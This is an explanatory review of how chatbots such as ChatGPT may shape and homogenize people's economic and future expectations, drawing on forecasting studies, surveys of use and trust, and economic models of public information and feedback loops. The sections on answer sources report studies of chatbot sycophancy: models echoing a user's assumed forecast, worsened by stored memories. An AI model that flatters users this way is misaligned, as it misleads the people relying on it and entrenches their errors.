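# Conversational AI as a source of people's expectations about the future

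## How a chatbot's answer can become a person's expectation

People have recently begun to use conversational AI as a source for their views about the future. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on a great deal of text to continue it, and then train further to answer people. People now ask chatbots questions about prices, jobs, the climate or technology that they might once have asked a relative or a bank, or looked up in a newspaper. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science study whether the answers change what people expect and want, and whether they make people's expectations more alike.

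Suppose someone with an ageing car asks a chatbot whether prices will rise over the next year, and whether to buy a replacement now. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) put the first question to GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. The first reply gave U.S. inflation of 2.9% for May 2024, falling to 2.3% by May 2025. Someone who reads this and concludes that prices will rise by a little over 2% has formed an *expectation*, a belief about what will happen that can be stated as a number, a probability or a direction.

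Besides a number, the car question may involve the owner's *attitude*, meaning support for or opposition to something, such as higher interest rates or a tax on petrol. The purchase may also reflect an *aspiration*, a future the person wants and might work towards, such as a job in the next town. One of these can change without the others changing much. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) describes an experiment in which information about social mobility raised people's estimate of the chance of staying in the poorest fifth by 9.7 percentage points but hardly changed their views on policy.

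Expectations matter because people act on them. Economists usually explain a person's choices by their preferences, what they can afford and their beliefs, and a forecast can change the beliefs alone. Haaland and colleagues report that a rise of 10 percentage points in the perceived likelihood of a recession cut planned consumption growth by 13% of a standard deviation, and that homeowners who came to expect prices one percentage point higher were 2.5 points less likely to sell within six months. Researchers have used the same method to study schooling, the choice of a degree subject and voting. Whole economies can respond too. In the model behind the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, news that productivity will be higher in a year raises output and inflation immediately, although only expectations have changed.

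A forecast of higher inflation might lead one reader to buy the car now and another to save instead. In textbook theory, people buy before prices go up, but the evidence is mixed. *Why Survey-Based Subjective Expectations are Meaningful and Important* (D'Acunto and Weber, 2024) reviews studies in which households in Germany, France, Sweden and the UK that expected inflation to increase were more likely to call it a good time for large purchases, while an American survey showed no such link overall. *What Households Think Monetary Policy Does* (Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 25,000 U.S. households in which those who came to expect more inflation planned to spend less, probably to build up a buffer. *Pass-through*, which is how much a change in an expectation changes what a person plans or does, can be zero or negative.

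### Where the answer comes from

An LLM writes a reply word by word, drawing each word partly at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same question can therefore bring different figures an hour apart. Which figures are likely depends first on the training text. If commentators write more about crises than about quiet years, a model can pick up the same emphasis. The training text also ends at a certain date. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026) used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training text ended in September 2021, before UK prices surged. In *ChatMacro*, GPT-4 Turbo's year-ahead forecasts started from much the same level month after month, regardless of actual inflation.

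Training data can also make models similar, since companies train on large, overlapping portions of the public internet. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) lists this overlap, similar later training and similar design as possible reasons why rival models make similar forecasting errors, but does not test which matters most.

Developers next train the model on example questions and answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Its effect on the variety of answers is easiest to see with trivial questions. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree in one word, and 95% of the answers were "oak". The models' answers were more concentrated than recorded human answers in 18 of 20 categories. In the open models whose intermediate versions Parikh could examine, fine-tuning moved answers towards the most common one more than any other stage did.

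A chatbot's answer may only reflect what was already in its training text. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small model on examples that included a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of its answers. The sandwich metaphor took hold only after five to seven repetitions in the training examples, whereas a single extra example strengthened a comparison the model already favoured.

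Next, people, or other models standing in for them, compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Raters may want an assistant to say something different from what they would say themselves, a difference central to *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026). For example, a rater who thinks that prices always go up may still reward a calm answer that gives a range. Training can also amplify small quirks in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated single features of answers and found that automated raters trained on human preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

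How much variety a model loses at each training stage depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of one open model. The version trained on examples written by just two other models lost 62% of its original variety in meaning at fine-tuning and another 4% at the preference stage. The version trained on broader examples lost 38% and then 23%. Both kept little more than a third of their original variety. Some of that loss is welcome because wrong answers disappear. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one coding test, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

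None of these experiments concerned inflation, and researchers disagree about how to measure the sameness of answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a prominent study that counted two answers as convergent when their similarity score passed 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed 0.8, because both answers responded to the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues corrected for this. They also got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, which suggests that users can still draw a good deal of variety from the model.

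Three further ingredients arrive at the moment of asking. The first is live web search. It can repair an out-of-date forecast, but it may also put the same few pages behind the answers that thousands of people receive. When Alam and colleagues supplied GPT-4 Turbo with the top ten results from Bing, its forecasts moved more without clearly becoming more accurate. (The sources it listed were no guide to the number either: they found no significant correlation between the two.)

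A chatbot's advice depends on how people word their questions and on their circumstances, as well as on the model. For this reason, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had a representative sample of adults write their own requests for help with spending and investing. The question "Should I buy before prices jump again?" already assumes that prices will rise, and a chatbot prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with what the user already thinks, may repeat that forecast.

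Stored information about the user can make a chatbot more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), systems that extract and keep memories of past conversations were more sycophantic than models that simply reread the old chats. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for most models, with Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 as exceptions. Memory therefore makes answers less uniform across users, but this isn't reassuring, because two people with opposite fears about prices could each have their fears confirmed.

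### Four links from one answer to many people

*Homogenization* occurs when a shared influence reduces the spread of people's expectations or the variety of their ideas. Spiro lists three conditions for harm from shared AI forecasts: the models have systematic biases, the biases are correlated across models, and people absorb them. When considering the general public, who may never ask an AI for a forecast, it is clearer to work with four links.

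1. **People ask.** They consult chatbots about the future in particular, and read the reply. Surveys and logs of real conversations bear on this.
2. **The answers lean, or agree with one another.** Comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals a lean. To find out whether answers agree, researchers put the same question to several models, in several wordings and on behalf of different users.
3. **People move towards the answers.** Only a randomized experiment can cleanly separate the effect of the chatbot from the news that everyone heard that week.
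4. **Many people share the movement.** The evidence has to cover a whole group and show its members ending closer together than they would have without the chatbot. Some experiments report this; otherwise it takes observation of investors, forecasters or households over time.

All four conditions must hold for chatbots to make people's expectations more alike, and the fourth can fail even when the third holds. For example, if sycophantic answers make optimists more optimistic and pessimists more pessimistic, everyone's expectations change but they end up further apart.

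People's expectations about prices differ widely, so they have plenty of room to converge. D'Acunto and Weber report that the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of U.S. households' inflation expectations has reached 15 percentage points. One reason is that people rely on what they see themselves. In a survey of about 43,000 American consumers, the most common source of information was their own shopping, followed by the shopping of family and friends. People were three times less likely to mention newspapers, television or radio. A chatbot that gave everyone the same figure would provide a common source to people who have mostly relied on private ones. But they would still shop, and the prices they saw would pull their expectations back towards local prices. People also fit new information into the stories they already tell about inflation, and Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026)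 found that these stories vary widely across more than 10,000 U.S. households.

Convergence is not harmful in itself, because people may converge on the truth, but nobody knows at the time what the truth is. In April 2026, Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko reported on a University of Texas blog that the average American expected inflation above 6%, while Federal Reserve officials predicted less than 3%. A chatbot that repeated the official figure would seem to be correcting a popular error, but the two economists thought the public was probably right. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports simulations of the harmful case, in which a group of artificial agents in a feedback loop with an LLM converged, with great confidence, on a wrong belief.

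### How researchers measure leans, errors and convergence

*Dispersion* is how far people's expectations lie from one another, usually measured by the standard deviation. If three people expect inflation of 2%, 6% and 10%, their average is 6% and their standard deviation is about 3.3 percentage points. If a chatbot leads all three to add two points, the average rises to 8% but the dispersion stays the same. If each instead moves halfway towards a chatbot's answer of 3%, their expectations become 2.5%, 4.5% and 6.5%, and the dispersion halves. When a study reports only the average, readers cannot tell whether people's expectations have become more alike. The registration of *Real-Time Inflation Expectations*, a Japanese experiment on households and AI systems, therefore lists the level, bias and dispersion of expectations as separate outcomes.

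Evaluating forecasts of events starts with the signed error, which is the forecast probability minus 1 if the event happened, or minus 0 if it did not. For example, a chatbot might give an 80% chance that inflation will exceed 3% and a 60% chance of a recession. If inflation exceeds 3% and there is no recession, the errors are −0.2 and +0.6.

*Directional bias* is a tendency to err in the same direction, measured by the average signed error. Here it is +0.2, so the forecasts overestimated the chance of the events on average. Two questions are too few to establish a bias, but the same average over several hundred would indicate a serious one. The *Brier score* squares each error before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. Here it is (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

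*Error correlation* measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much two forecasters miss on the same questions and in the same direction. A high value means that a second chatbot adds little to the first. It doesn't necessarily show a shared bias, because both forecasters face the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors and a correlation of 1, even if all they share is ignorance. A more informative comparison is with people forecasting the same questions, but Spiro's benchmark for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research on human crowds.

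The evidence for the third link comes mostly from *information experiments*, which give a piece of information to a random group of people and compare their later beliefs with those of people who did not get it. In the design Coibion (2025) uses, researchers ask people for their expectations and planned decisions, inform one group at random, ask for expectations again, and finally measure what people did. In *Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) ran such an experiment with nearly 20,000 Americans, testing eight kinds of information. D'Acunto and Weber report that a figure given on its own, such as the current inflation rate, lowered expectations by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. A newspaper article on the central bank's decision had half the effect, because Americans discount what they read in newspapers.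 About two thirds of the effect on expectations had disappeared after three months.

Researchers often express the result as a learning rate, which is how far a person moves from their first belief toward the new information, as a share of the gap between the two. Haaland and colleagues cite a rate of 0.39 for inflation forecasts by professionals. At that rate, someone who expected 6% inflation would expect about 4.8% after seeing a forecast of 3%. People who receive no information may still revise their answer when they think about the question again, so some experiments give one group a high figure and the other a low one, a design that *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) calls active control. With chatbots, a conversation replaces the figure, and the comparison group might talk to the same chatbot about something else.

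Effects on attitudes and behaviour are usually much smaller than effects on beliefs, so detecting them takes larger samples. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 15% of a standard deviation. If a chatbot experiment with 100 people per group finds no change in what they plan to buy, the chatbot may still have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

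## Surveys of who asks chatbots about the future and who trusts the answer

A chatbot can directly shape the expectations only of people who read its answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. In it, 49% said they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 24% of all adults said they use one daily. In August 2024, 33% said they had *ever used* a chatbot. That earlier wording also counts people who tried one and stopped, so the real rise in use may be larger than 16 points.

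Chatbot users are younger and richer than the general public. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The share is 66% in upper-income families and 41% in lower-income families. Men and women are about equally likely to use a chatbot, but more men use one every day (27% compared with 20%). If chatbots change what people expect, the change should appear first among the young and the well-off.

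Like most opinion polls now, Pew's survey has a low overall response rate, which weakens its sample. Of the panel members Pew invited, 87% answered, but the rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and many other traits, but weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a liking for new gadgets.

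Other rich countries show a similar pattern. According to OECD figures cited by the technology think tank ITIF (2026), 36.8% of people in the OECD's mostly rich member countries used generative AI in 2025. The OECD (2026) reports a gap of 53.6 percentage points between age groups, but only 4.2 between men and women. Three quarters of students aged 16 and over use these tools, compared with 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

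All these figures depend on people remembering what they did, but web traffic offers a partial check. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), the OECD's AI team divided estimates of monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites by population in 37 countries, including India, Brazil and Türkiye. The average rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%, and in Japan and Türkiye it more than doubled during 2025. The share of visitors aged 35 and over also grew, from 38% in February 2024 to 48% two years later. However, these estimates come from a commercial firm's panel and modelling, and they leave out anyone who uses only the phone app.

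Some people consult an LLM without knowing it. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. Someone who searches for "will mortgage rates fall" and reads the summary may honestly tell a pollster that they have never asked an AI anything.

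### What people ask about

Pew asked about nine uses of chatbots. The most common was searching for information, which 42% of all adults do. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. A fifth of adults get medical advice from them, 13% get news and 10% look for emotional support. The list did not include money, careers, climate or forecasts. A car owner wondering whether to buy before prices rise would probably have ticked "to search for information", as would someone looking for a recipe. The 42% is therefore the share of adults who might ask a chatbot about the future, and the share who do could be far smaller.

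News is probably the category closest to economic expectations. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier, with much of the growth in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Across 45 markets, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42% of users), ahead of getting the latest news (35%). Follow-up questions can easily become requests for forecasts, such as when a reader asks what a war will do to the price of petrol.

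People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, against 7% of people who get news once a day. The typical user therefore has many other sources, which should limit the chatbot's influence. People with few other sources, whom a chatbot could influence most, mostly don't use one for news.

Young people ask AI for advice more than for news. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians use AI daily, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and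 the UK.

The 68% figure doesn't separate advice about a quarrel with a friend from advice about choosing a degree. Still, people of this age are choosing courses and first jobs, so chatbots could affect their aspirations even if only a small part of the advice is about careers. The figure for daily use also seems inconsistent with Pew's finding that a third of American adults under 50 use chatbots every day. Differences in age, country and wording may explain the gap, but it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on either number.

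OpenAI's own records are consistent with the Gallup figure. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%. That count doesn't rely on people's memory, though "practical advice" is hardly a narrower category than "advice".

An older survey suggests that people are reluctant to use AI for financial advice. *Survey evidence on gen AI and households* (Aldasoro, Armantier and colleagues, 2024) used answers from 893 American household heads, collected in February 2024 through the New York Fed survey that tracks households' inflation expectations. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to use AI for various purposes over the next year. Financial and medical advice received the lowest ratings, below education, work and leisure.

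Those intentions may be out of date. Two years later, 42% of chatbot users told Pew that they got medical advice from one. If people have become that much less reluctant to take medical advice from chatbots, the same may be true of financial advice, so the 2024 answers are not a reliable description of the present. Transcripts of what households ask and records of what investors do are better evidence than stated intentions.

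### Whom people trust

The same household heads also rated, again from 1 to 7, how much less or more they would trust AI tools than services run by people. They trusted AI less in every area, and least in banking, public policy and health. In banking and public policy, people might otherwise turn to an adviser or an official forecast. But nobody asked them to choose between a chatbot's inflation figure and the central bank's, and a person who wouldn't let an AI run their bank account might still believe its answer about prices.

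People also trust chatbots less than the news media, at least for news. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. A University of South Carolina survey of American adults seems to contradict this, since respondents reported more confidence in AI tools than in political parties or media outlets. But the two questions probably measure different things, because someone can trust ChatGPT to draft a letter without trusting its account of an election.

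Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust, but it is just as plausible that people who already trusted chatbots were more likely to start using them. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason for not using them. The users' figure is the relevant one for predicting influence, since only users read the answers, and it is more than twice the public average.

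Even so, 44% is less than half, so many people ask chatbots without trusting the answers. In the polling firm Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then softened, while reported use kept rising. Some users check the answers. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people use chatbots for news, and 4%, a little under half of those users, say they always or often click through to the original source. The 4% is probably an overestimate, because people like to present themselves as careful readers.

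Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which covers 47 countries, reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, against 39% in advanced ones. Some of the people in emerging economies who trust AI may know little about it. Futurism reports a Pew poll in which roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The comparison between countries is shaky in any case, because a question that is easy to understand in one country can confuse people in another, as Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

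Trust ratings are a poor measure of how much chatbots change people's beliefs. Newspaper articles change Americans' inflation expectations even though the public distrusts newspapers, and a chatbot that few people say they trust could do the same.

### How far apart people already are

Researchers need to know how widely people's views differ now to tell whether chatbots bring them closer together. Pew's question about the effect of AI on society over the next 20 years provides one baseline. In February 2026, 4% of American adults expected a very positive effect and 12% a somewhat positive one. Another 31% thought good and bad would balance, 20% expected a somewhat negative effect, 20% a very negative one, and 13% were not sure.

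Scoring the answers from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and leaving out the unsure, gives an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1. An even split between the two extremes would give a standard deviation of 2. This scoring treats the steps between answers as equal for convenience, and "positive" mixes what people expect with what they like. But anyone who repeats the question can compute the same statistics.

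Heavy use does not go with any one outlook, as Pew's breakdown by group shows.

| Group of US adults | Use chatbots | Expect a positive effect on society | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 16% | 40% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 30% | 24% |

Young adults and Asian adults use chatbots at similar rates but hold nearly opposite views of AI. In a global survey by Google, which sells AI, 69% of AI users and 86% of frequent users were more excited than concerned about the technology, compared with 53% of the public. Users in general may be more excited, but that is not evidence that using AI made them so, because people who are already enthusiastic are more likely to use it.

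Public opinion also differs widely from expert opinion on employment, the economy and healthcare, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of a yearly review of AI. A chatbot that repeated expert opinion could therefore change the public's views considerably.

The wording of a baseline question matters when the subject is jobs. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, found that 64% feared job losses from AI. The household heads surveyed in February 2024 had put the chance of losing their own current job to AI at 13% on average. Opinion may have become more pessimistic between the surveys, but the results are compatible even if it did not, because the first is a fear about society and the second is an expectation about oneself. A chatbot could change either one without changing the other.

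Repeating Pew's question in a few years will not show whether chatbots caused any convergence in users' views, because the group of people who use them keeps changing. At least a third of the Americans who used chatbots in February 2026 had not done so in August 2024. If users' views are closer together in the next survey, that may be because the newcomers already held more moderate views. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, starting before they first use a chatbot.

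## Theory of what happens when many people consult the same source

Averaging many people's estimates cancels out their independent errors, but not an error they all took from the same source. Suppose 100 people independently estimate next year's inflation. Their errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so each person's mean squared error is 9. They then all ask a chatbot, which gives everyone the same figure. Its error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and is unrelated to theirs. Each person gives the chatbot's figure a weight of 0.3 and their own estimate 0.7. The weight of 0.3 is a little below the learning rate of 0.39 that Haaland and colleagues cite for professional forecasts.

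Each person's mean squared error halves, from 9 to 0.7² × 9 + 0.3² × 1 = 4.5. Their estimates also move closer together, with the standard deviation falling from 3 to 2.1.

But the average of the 100 estimates gets worse. Before anyone asks the chatbot, high and low errors mostly cancel, and the average has an error variance of 9/100, or 0.09. Afterwards, people's own errors contribute 0.7² × 0.09, or about 0.04. The chatbot's error adds another 0.09, which doesn't cancel in a group of any size because everyone shares the same error. The total is about 0.13. In a group of fewer than 51 people, the chatbot would improve the average.

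Real people's errors are correlated because they read the same headlines and notice the same petrol prices. If the correlation is 0.1, the average starts with an error variance of about 0.98, and consulting the chatbot reduces it to 0.57. A correlation of only about 0.01 is enough for the average to improve. People's estimates become 30% less spread out whether the average improves or worsens, so researchers who find convergence can't tell from that alone which has happened.

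The weight of 0.3 is also far below the 0.9 that a person who only wants to be right should give the chatbot.

| Weight on the chatbot | Each person's mean squared error | Error variance of the average, if people's errors are independent | Error variance of the average, if they correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

If the errors were independent, the best weight for the average would be only about 0.08. The average matters to a central bank that reads household surveys and to anyone who relies on a market price, but not to someone deciding whether to replace a car.

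These gains shrink if the chatbot shares the crowd's mistakes, as it might after training on what the crowd wrote. In the case with a correlation of 0.1, if the chatbot's error is exactly the part that people's errors have in common, each person's mean squared error still falls from 9 to about 4.9, but the error variance of the average falls only from 0.98 to 0.94. Likewise, if everyone overestimates inflation by one point and the chatbot does too, the average stays one point too high whatever weight people give the chatbot, and people would notice only that they now agree more.

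### When people also care what others expect

The discussion so far has assumed that people only want to be right. But a café owner setting next year's prices wants to keep up with costs without charging much more than the café opposite. Morris and Shin modelled decisions of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). Each person sees a public signal, such as an official forecast, and a private signal of their own. A signal's precision is 1 divided by its error variance, and is *a* for the public signal and *b* for the private one. How much people care about matching others rather than the facts is *r*, which lies between 0 and 1.

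In Morris and Shin's model, *a* is the precision of the public signal, *b* is the precision of each person's private signal, and *r* is the weight each person puts on matching others rather than on being right about the facts. A person who cares only about the facts gives the public signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium, people give it a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)). With *a* = *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

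Suppose the official forecast is 3% and the café owner's own observations suggest 6%. Her best estimate is 4.5%. Her rivals have also seen the 3%, and she expects their private observations to centre on 4.5%, so she expects their estimates to average 3.75%. By the same reasoning, she thinks they expect an average of about 3.4% from everyone else. Each further step brings the expected average closer to 3%, the only figure she knows they all have. She ends up acting as if inflation will be 4%. Her reasoning is sound, but any error in the official forecast now affects prices more than the forecast's accuracy justifies.

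Morris and Shin concluded that a more precise public signal can leave society worse off. In their model, people who gain by matching others do so at other people's expense, so society gains only when people act on the facts. They also warned that people who rely less on private information have less reason to pay for it.

The harm occurs in a narrow range. Svensson (2006), a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that it requires *r* to exceed 0.5 and the public signal to be less than one eighth as precise as the private one. In the café example, the expected squared error is 1 without the public signal and 0.56 with it. Ideal weights would give 0.50, so the overreaction adds 0.06 to the error, much less than the signal removes. A chatbot could fall into the harmful range on questions where users have far more precise information than it does, such as rents in their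 own street, but this seems unlikely for national inflation.

In their reply to Svensson, *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), Morris, Shin and Tong accepted his conclusions and turned to the case of a flawed conventional wisdom, where the public signal repeats a mistake already present in the private ones. In one version of their two-person example, publishing a signal with half the error variance of the alternative gives a larger expected loss, 0.39 compared with 0.35, because the more precise signal shares an error with what people already believe. In the version Svensson preferred, the shared error has less influence on the public data, and publishing the more precise signal helps. For chatbots, the correlation between the model's errors and the public's may therefore matter more than the model's accuracy.

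Other objections concern the assumption that agreement has no social value. Svensson cites work by Angeletos and Pavan, and by Hellwig, in which coordination is useful in itself and better public information raises welfare. But Murayama found that in a network of people who want to match their contacts, public information can hurt less central people while helping the others.

A chatbot may not be a public signal. Everyone can look up the central bank's forecast and knows that others can too. Only the user sees a chatbot's reply, which varies with wording, chance and memory, and may differ from what other people received. The chatbot's error can be divided into a part common to all replies and a part specific to each one. In the example with 100 independent people, if each part makes up half of the chatbot's error variance, the error variance of the average stays at about 0.09 instead of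 rising to 0.13, and individuals gain as much as before.

The common part affects the average even if no user knows that anyone else has asked. But the extra weight in Morris and Shin's model arises only when people expect others to have received similar information. A café owner has this reason to give ChatGPT's answer extra weight only if she assumes that her rivals also use it. Morris and Shin found qualitatively similar effects when private signals shared an error, so the information doesn't have to be fully public. A chatbot's reply is best treated as partly public, and more so as the chatbot's use becomes common knowledge.

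People may also turn to chatbots because a chatbot's fluent paragraph is easier to follow than a central bank report. In Myatt and Wallace's *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games* (2012), people choose to pay attention to the clearest signals, even if these are less accurate.

### When models learn from the people they influence

The models above describe a single round of advice. But developers train new LLMs on what people write, which increasingly reflects the output of earlier LLMs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models this loop formally with one LLM and a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. The people keep taking new measurements with some random error. They also see the LLM's estimate, which combines everyone's estimates, including their own. They treat it as independent evidence, so they count their own earlier views twice. The LLM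 then learns from their updated estimates, and the double counting continues.

The outcome depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the LLM's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the LLM, where 0 means ignoring the other's estimate and 1 means taking its stated confidence at face value. With *N* participants including the LLM, the group settles on a false value when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. This product measures how much of a belief's confidence returns after one round trip between the LLM and the people. When it exceeds 1, the returning confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence builds up only steadily, so early random errors outweigh everything people learn later. In numerical runs, the group approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but settled on a wrong answer in all 15 runs at 1.1.

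With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. This low threshold depends on the LLM adding up people's confidence as the group grows. If it averages their views instead, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the product is λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the LLM more than themselves. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people tend to place less trust in each source as groups get larger. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an LLM learns independently of people. Published inflation figures would expose a false belief about prices within months, while beliefs about the climate in 2080 would get no such check for decades.

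The same paper simulates the loop with language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. Another copy played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to their assigned level of trust. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, they began divided, with an average near the middle, and ended at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

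The simulation is weaker evidence than the formal model because the same LLM played every part. The convergence may come as much from the LLM's opinions, or its tendency to agree, as from the loop. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the world, a limitation the researchers hope to remove. The researchers also looked for the loop in real chat logs, with mixed results.

The loop can continue before a new model is released. With live web search, a chatbot may retrieve an article whose writer got the main points from a chatbot the week before. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that software for detecting AI text would miss such an article if a person wrote the words. Writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem without AI, but AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

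*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a feedback loop that is more dangerous when it runs faster. People each start with one private observation, then repeatedly average the views of those around them. An AI system also averages everyone's views and feeds the result back. The population reaches a consensus with or without the AI, so the model measures only whether the AI brings that consensus closer to the average of the original observations.

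In a population divided into a majority and a minority that mostly talk among themselves, the majority's views already count for too much. An AI that updates quickly absorbs this distortion and feeds it back. Above a certain speed, almost no choice of training weights improves the consensus across all the patterns of segregation and AI use that the model considers, though some choices do if the AI updates more slowly. Giving the majority too much weight in training always makes the consensus worse. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, "too much" means more than 80% of the training weight, compared with its 67% share of the population.

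Acemoglu and colleagues also find that several local, specialized systems improve on having no AI, and that replacing them with one global system worsens knowledge of at least one topic. The assumptions favour the local systems, because each one learns from the people who know its topic and has most influence on them. The model also allows no new observations after the start, so it leaves out an obvious drawback of slow updating. New prices appear every day, so inflation forecasts that update slowly will be out of date.

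### When people stop looking for themselves

If a chatbot makes one kind of information cheaper, people may neglect other kinds. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated 25 people who can buy a sample from the full range of knowledge, buy an AI sample from the middle of the range, which may be discounted, or buy nothing. The simulation estimates public knowledge from the latest 100 samples and measures its distance from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20% discount, and 0.40 with a 50% discount.

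The size of the effect depends on how much the AI leaves out. In these results, it never gives anything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which would exclude about 45% of cases in a bell curve. If the cutoff is two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. Peterson's simulated people can also learn from experience which kind of sample is more valuable. When they learn quickly, they go back to sampling the full range, and much of the damage disappears.

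Public knowledge keeps shrinking only if a new generation mistakes the narrowed range for the full one. Without that turnover, it loses its extremes once and then stops shrinking. For expectations about the future, the extremes are the unlikely outcomes, such as a year of 12% inflation. People who hear only the central forecast could be unprepared for a bad year, even if they are right about a typical one.

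Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on effort. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary of their work for general readers, uses investing as an example. An investor needs to know how stocks differ from government bonds, but also how much risk they can bear and what other income they have. People usually learn both kinds of knowledge together, and in doing so add a little to what everyone knows.

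An AI that gives accurate personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile. Each person loses nothing by making less effort, because their own contribution to general knowledge is tiny. But general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so it shrinks when fewer people add to it. Personal advice then becomes less useful too, since people need general knowledge to use it. In the model, welfare first rises and later falls as the AI's advice becomes more accurate.

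Knowledge can fall into a self-sustaining collapse only if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is above 4, which means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by more than a third. Below that level, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge, but knowledge recovers from low levels instead of disappearing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, and that the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI-generated knowledge in an extension of the model, where some general knowledge remains in the collapsed state.

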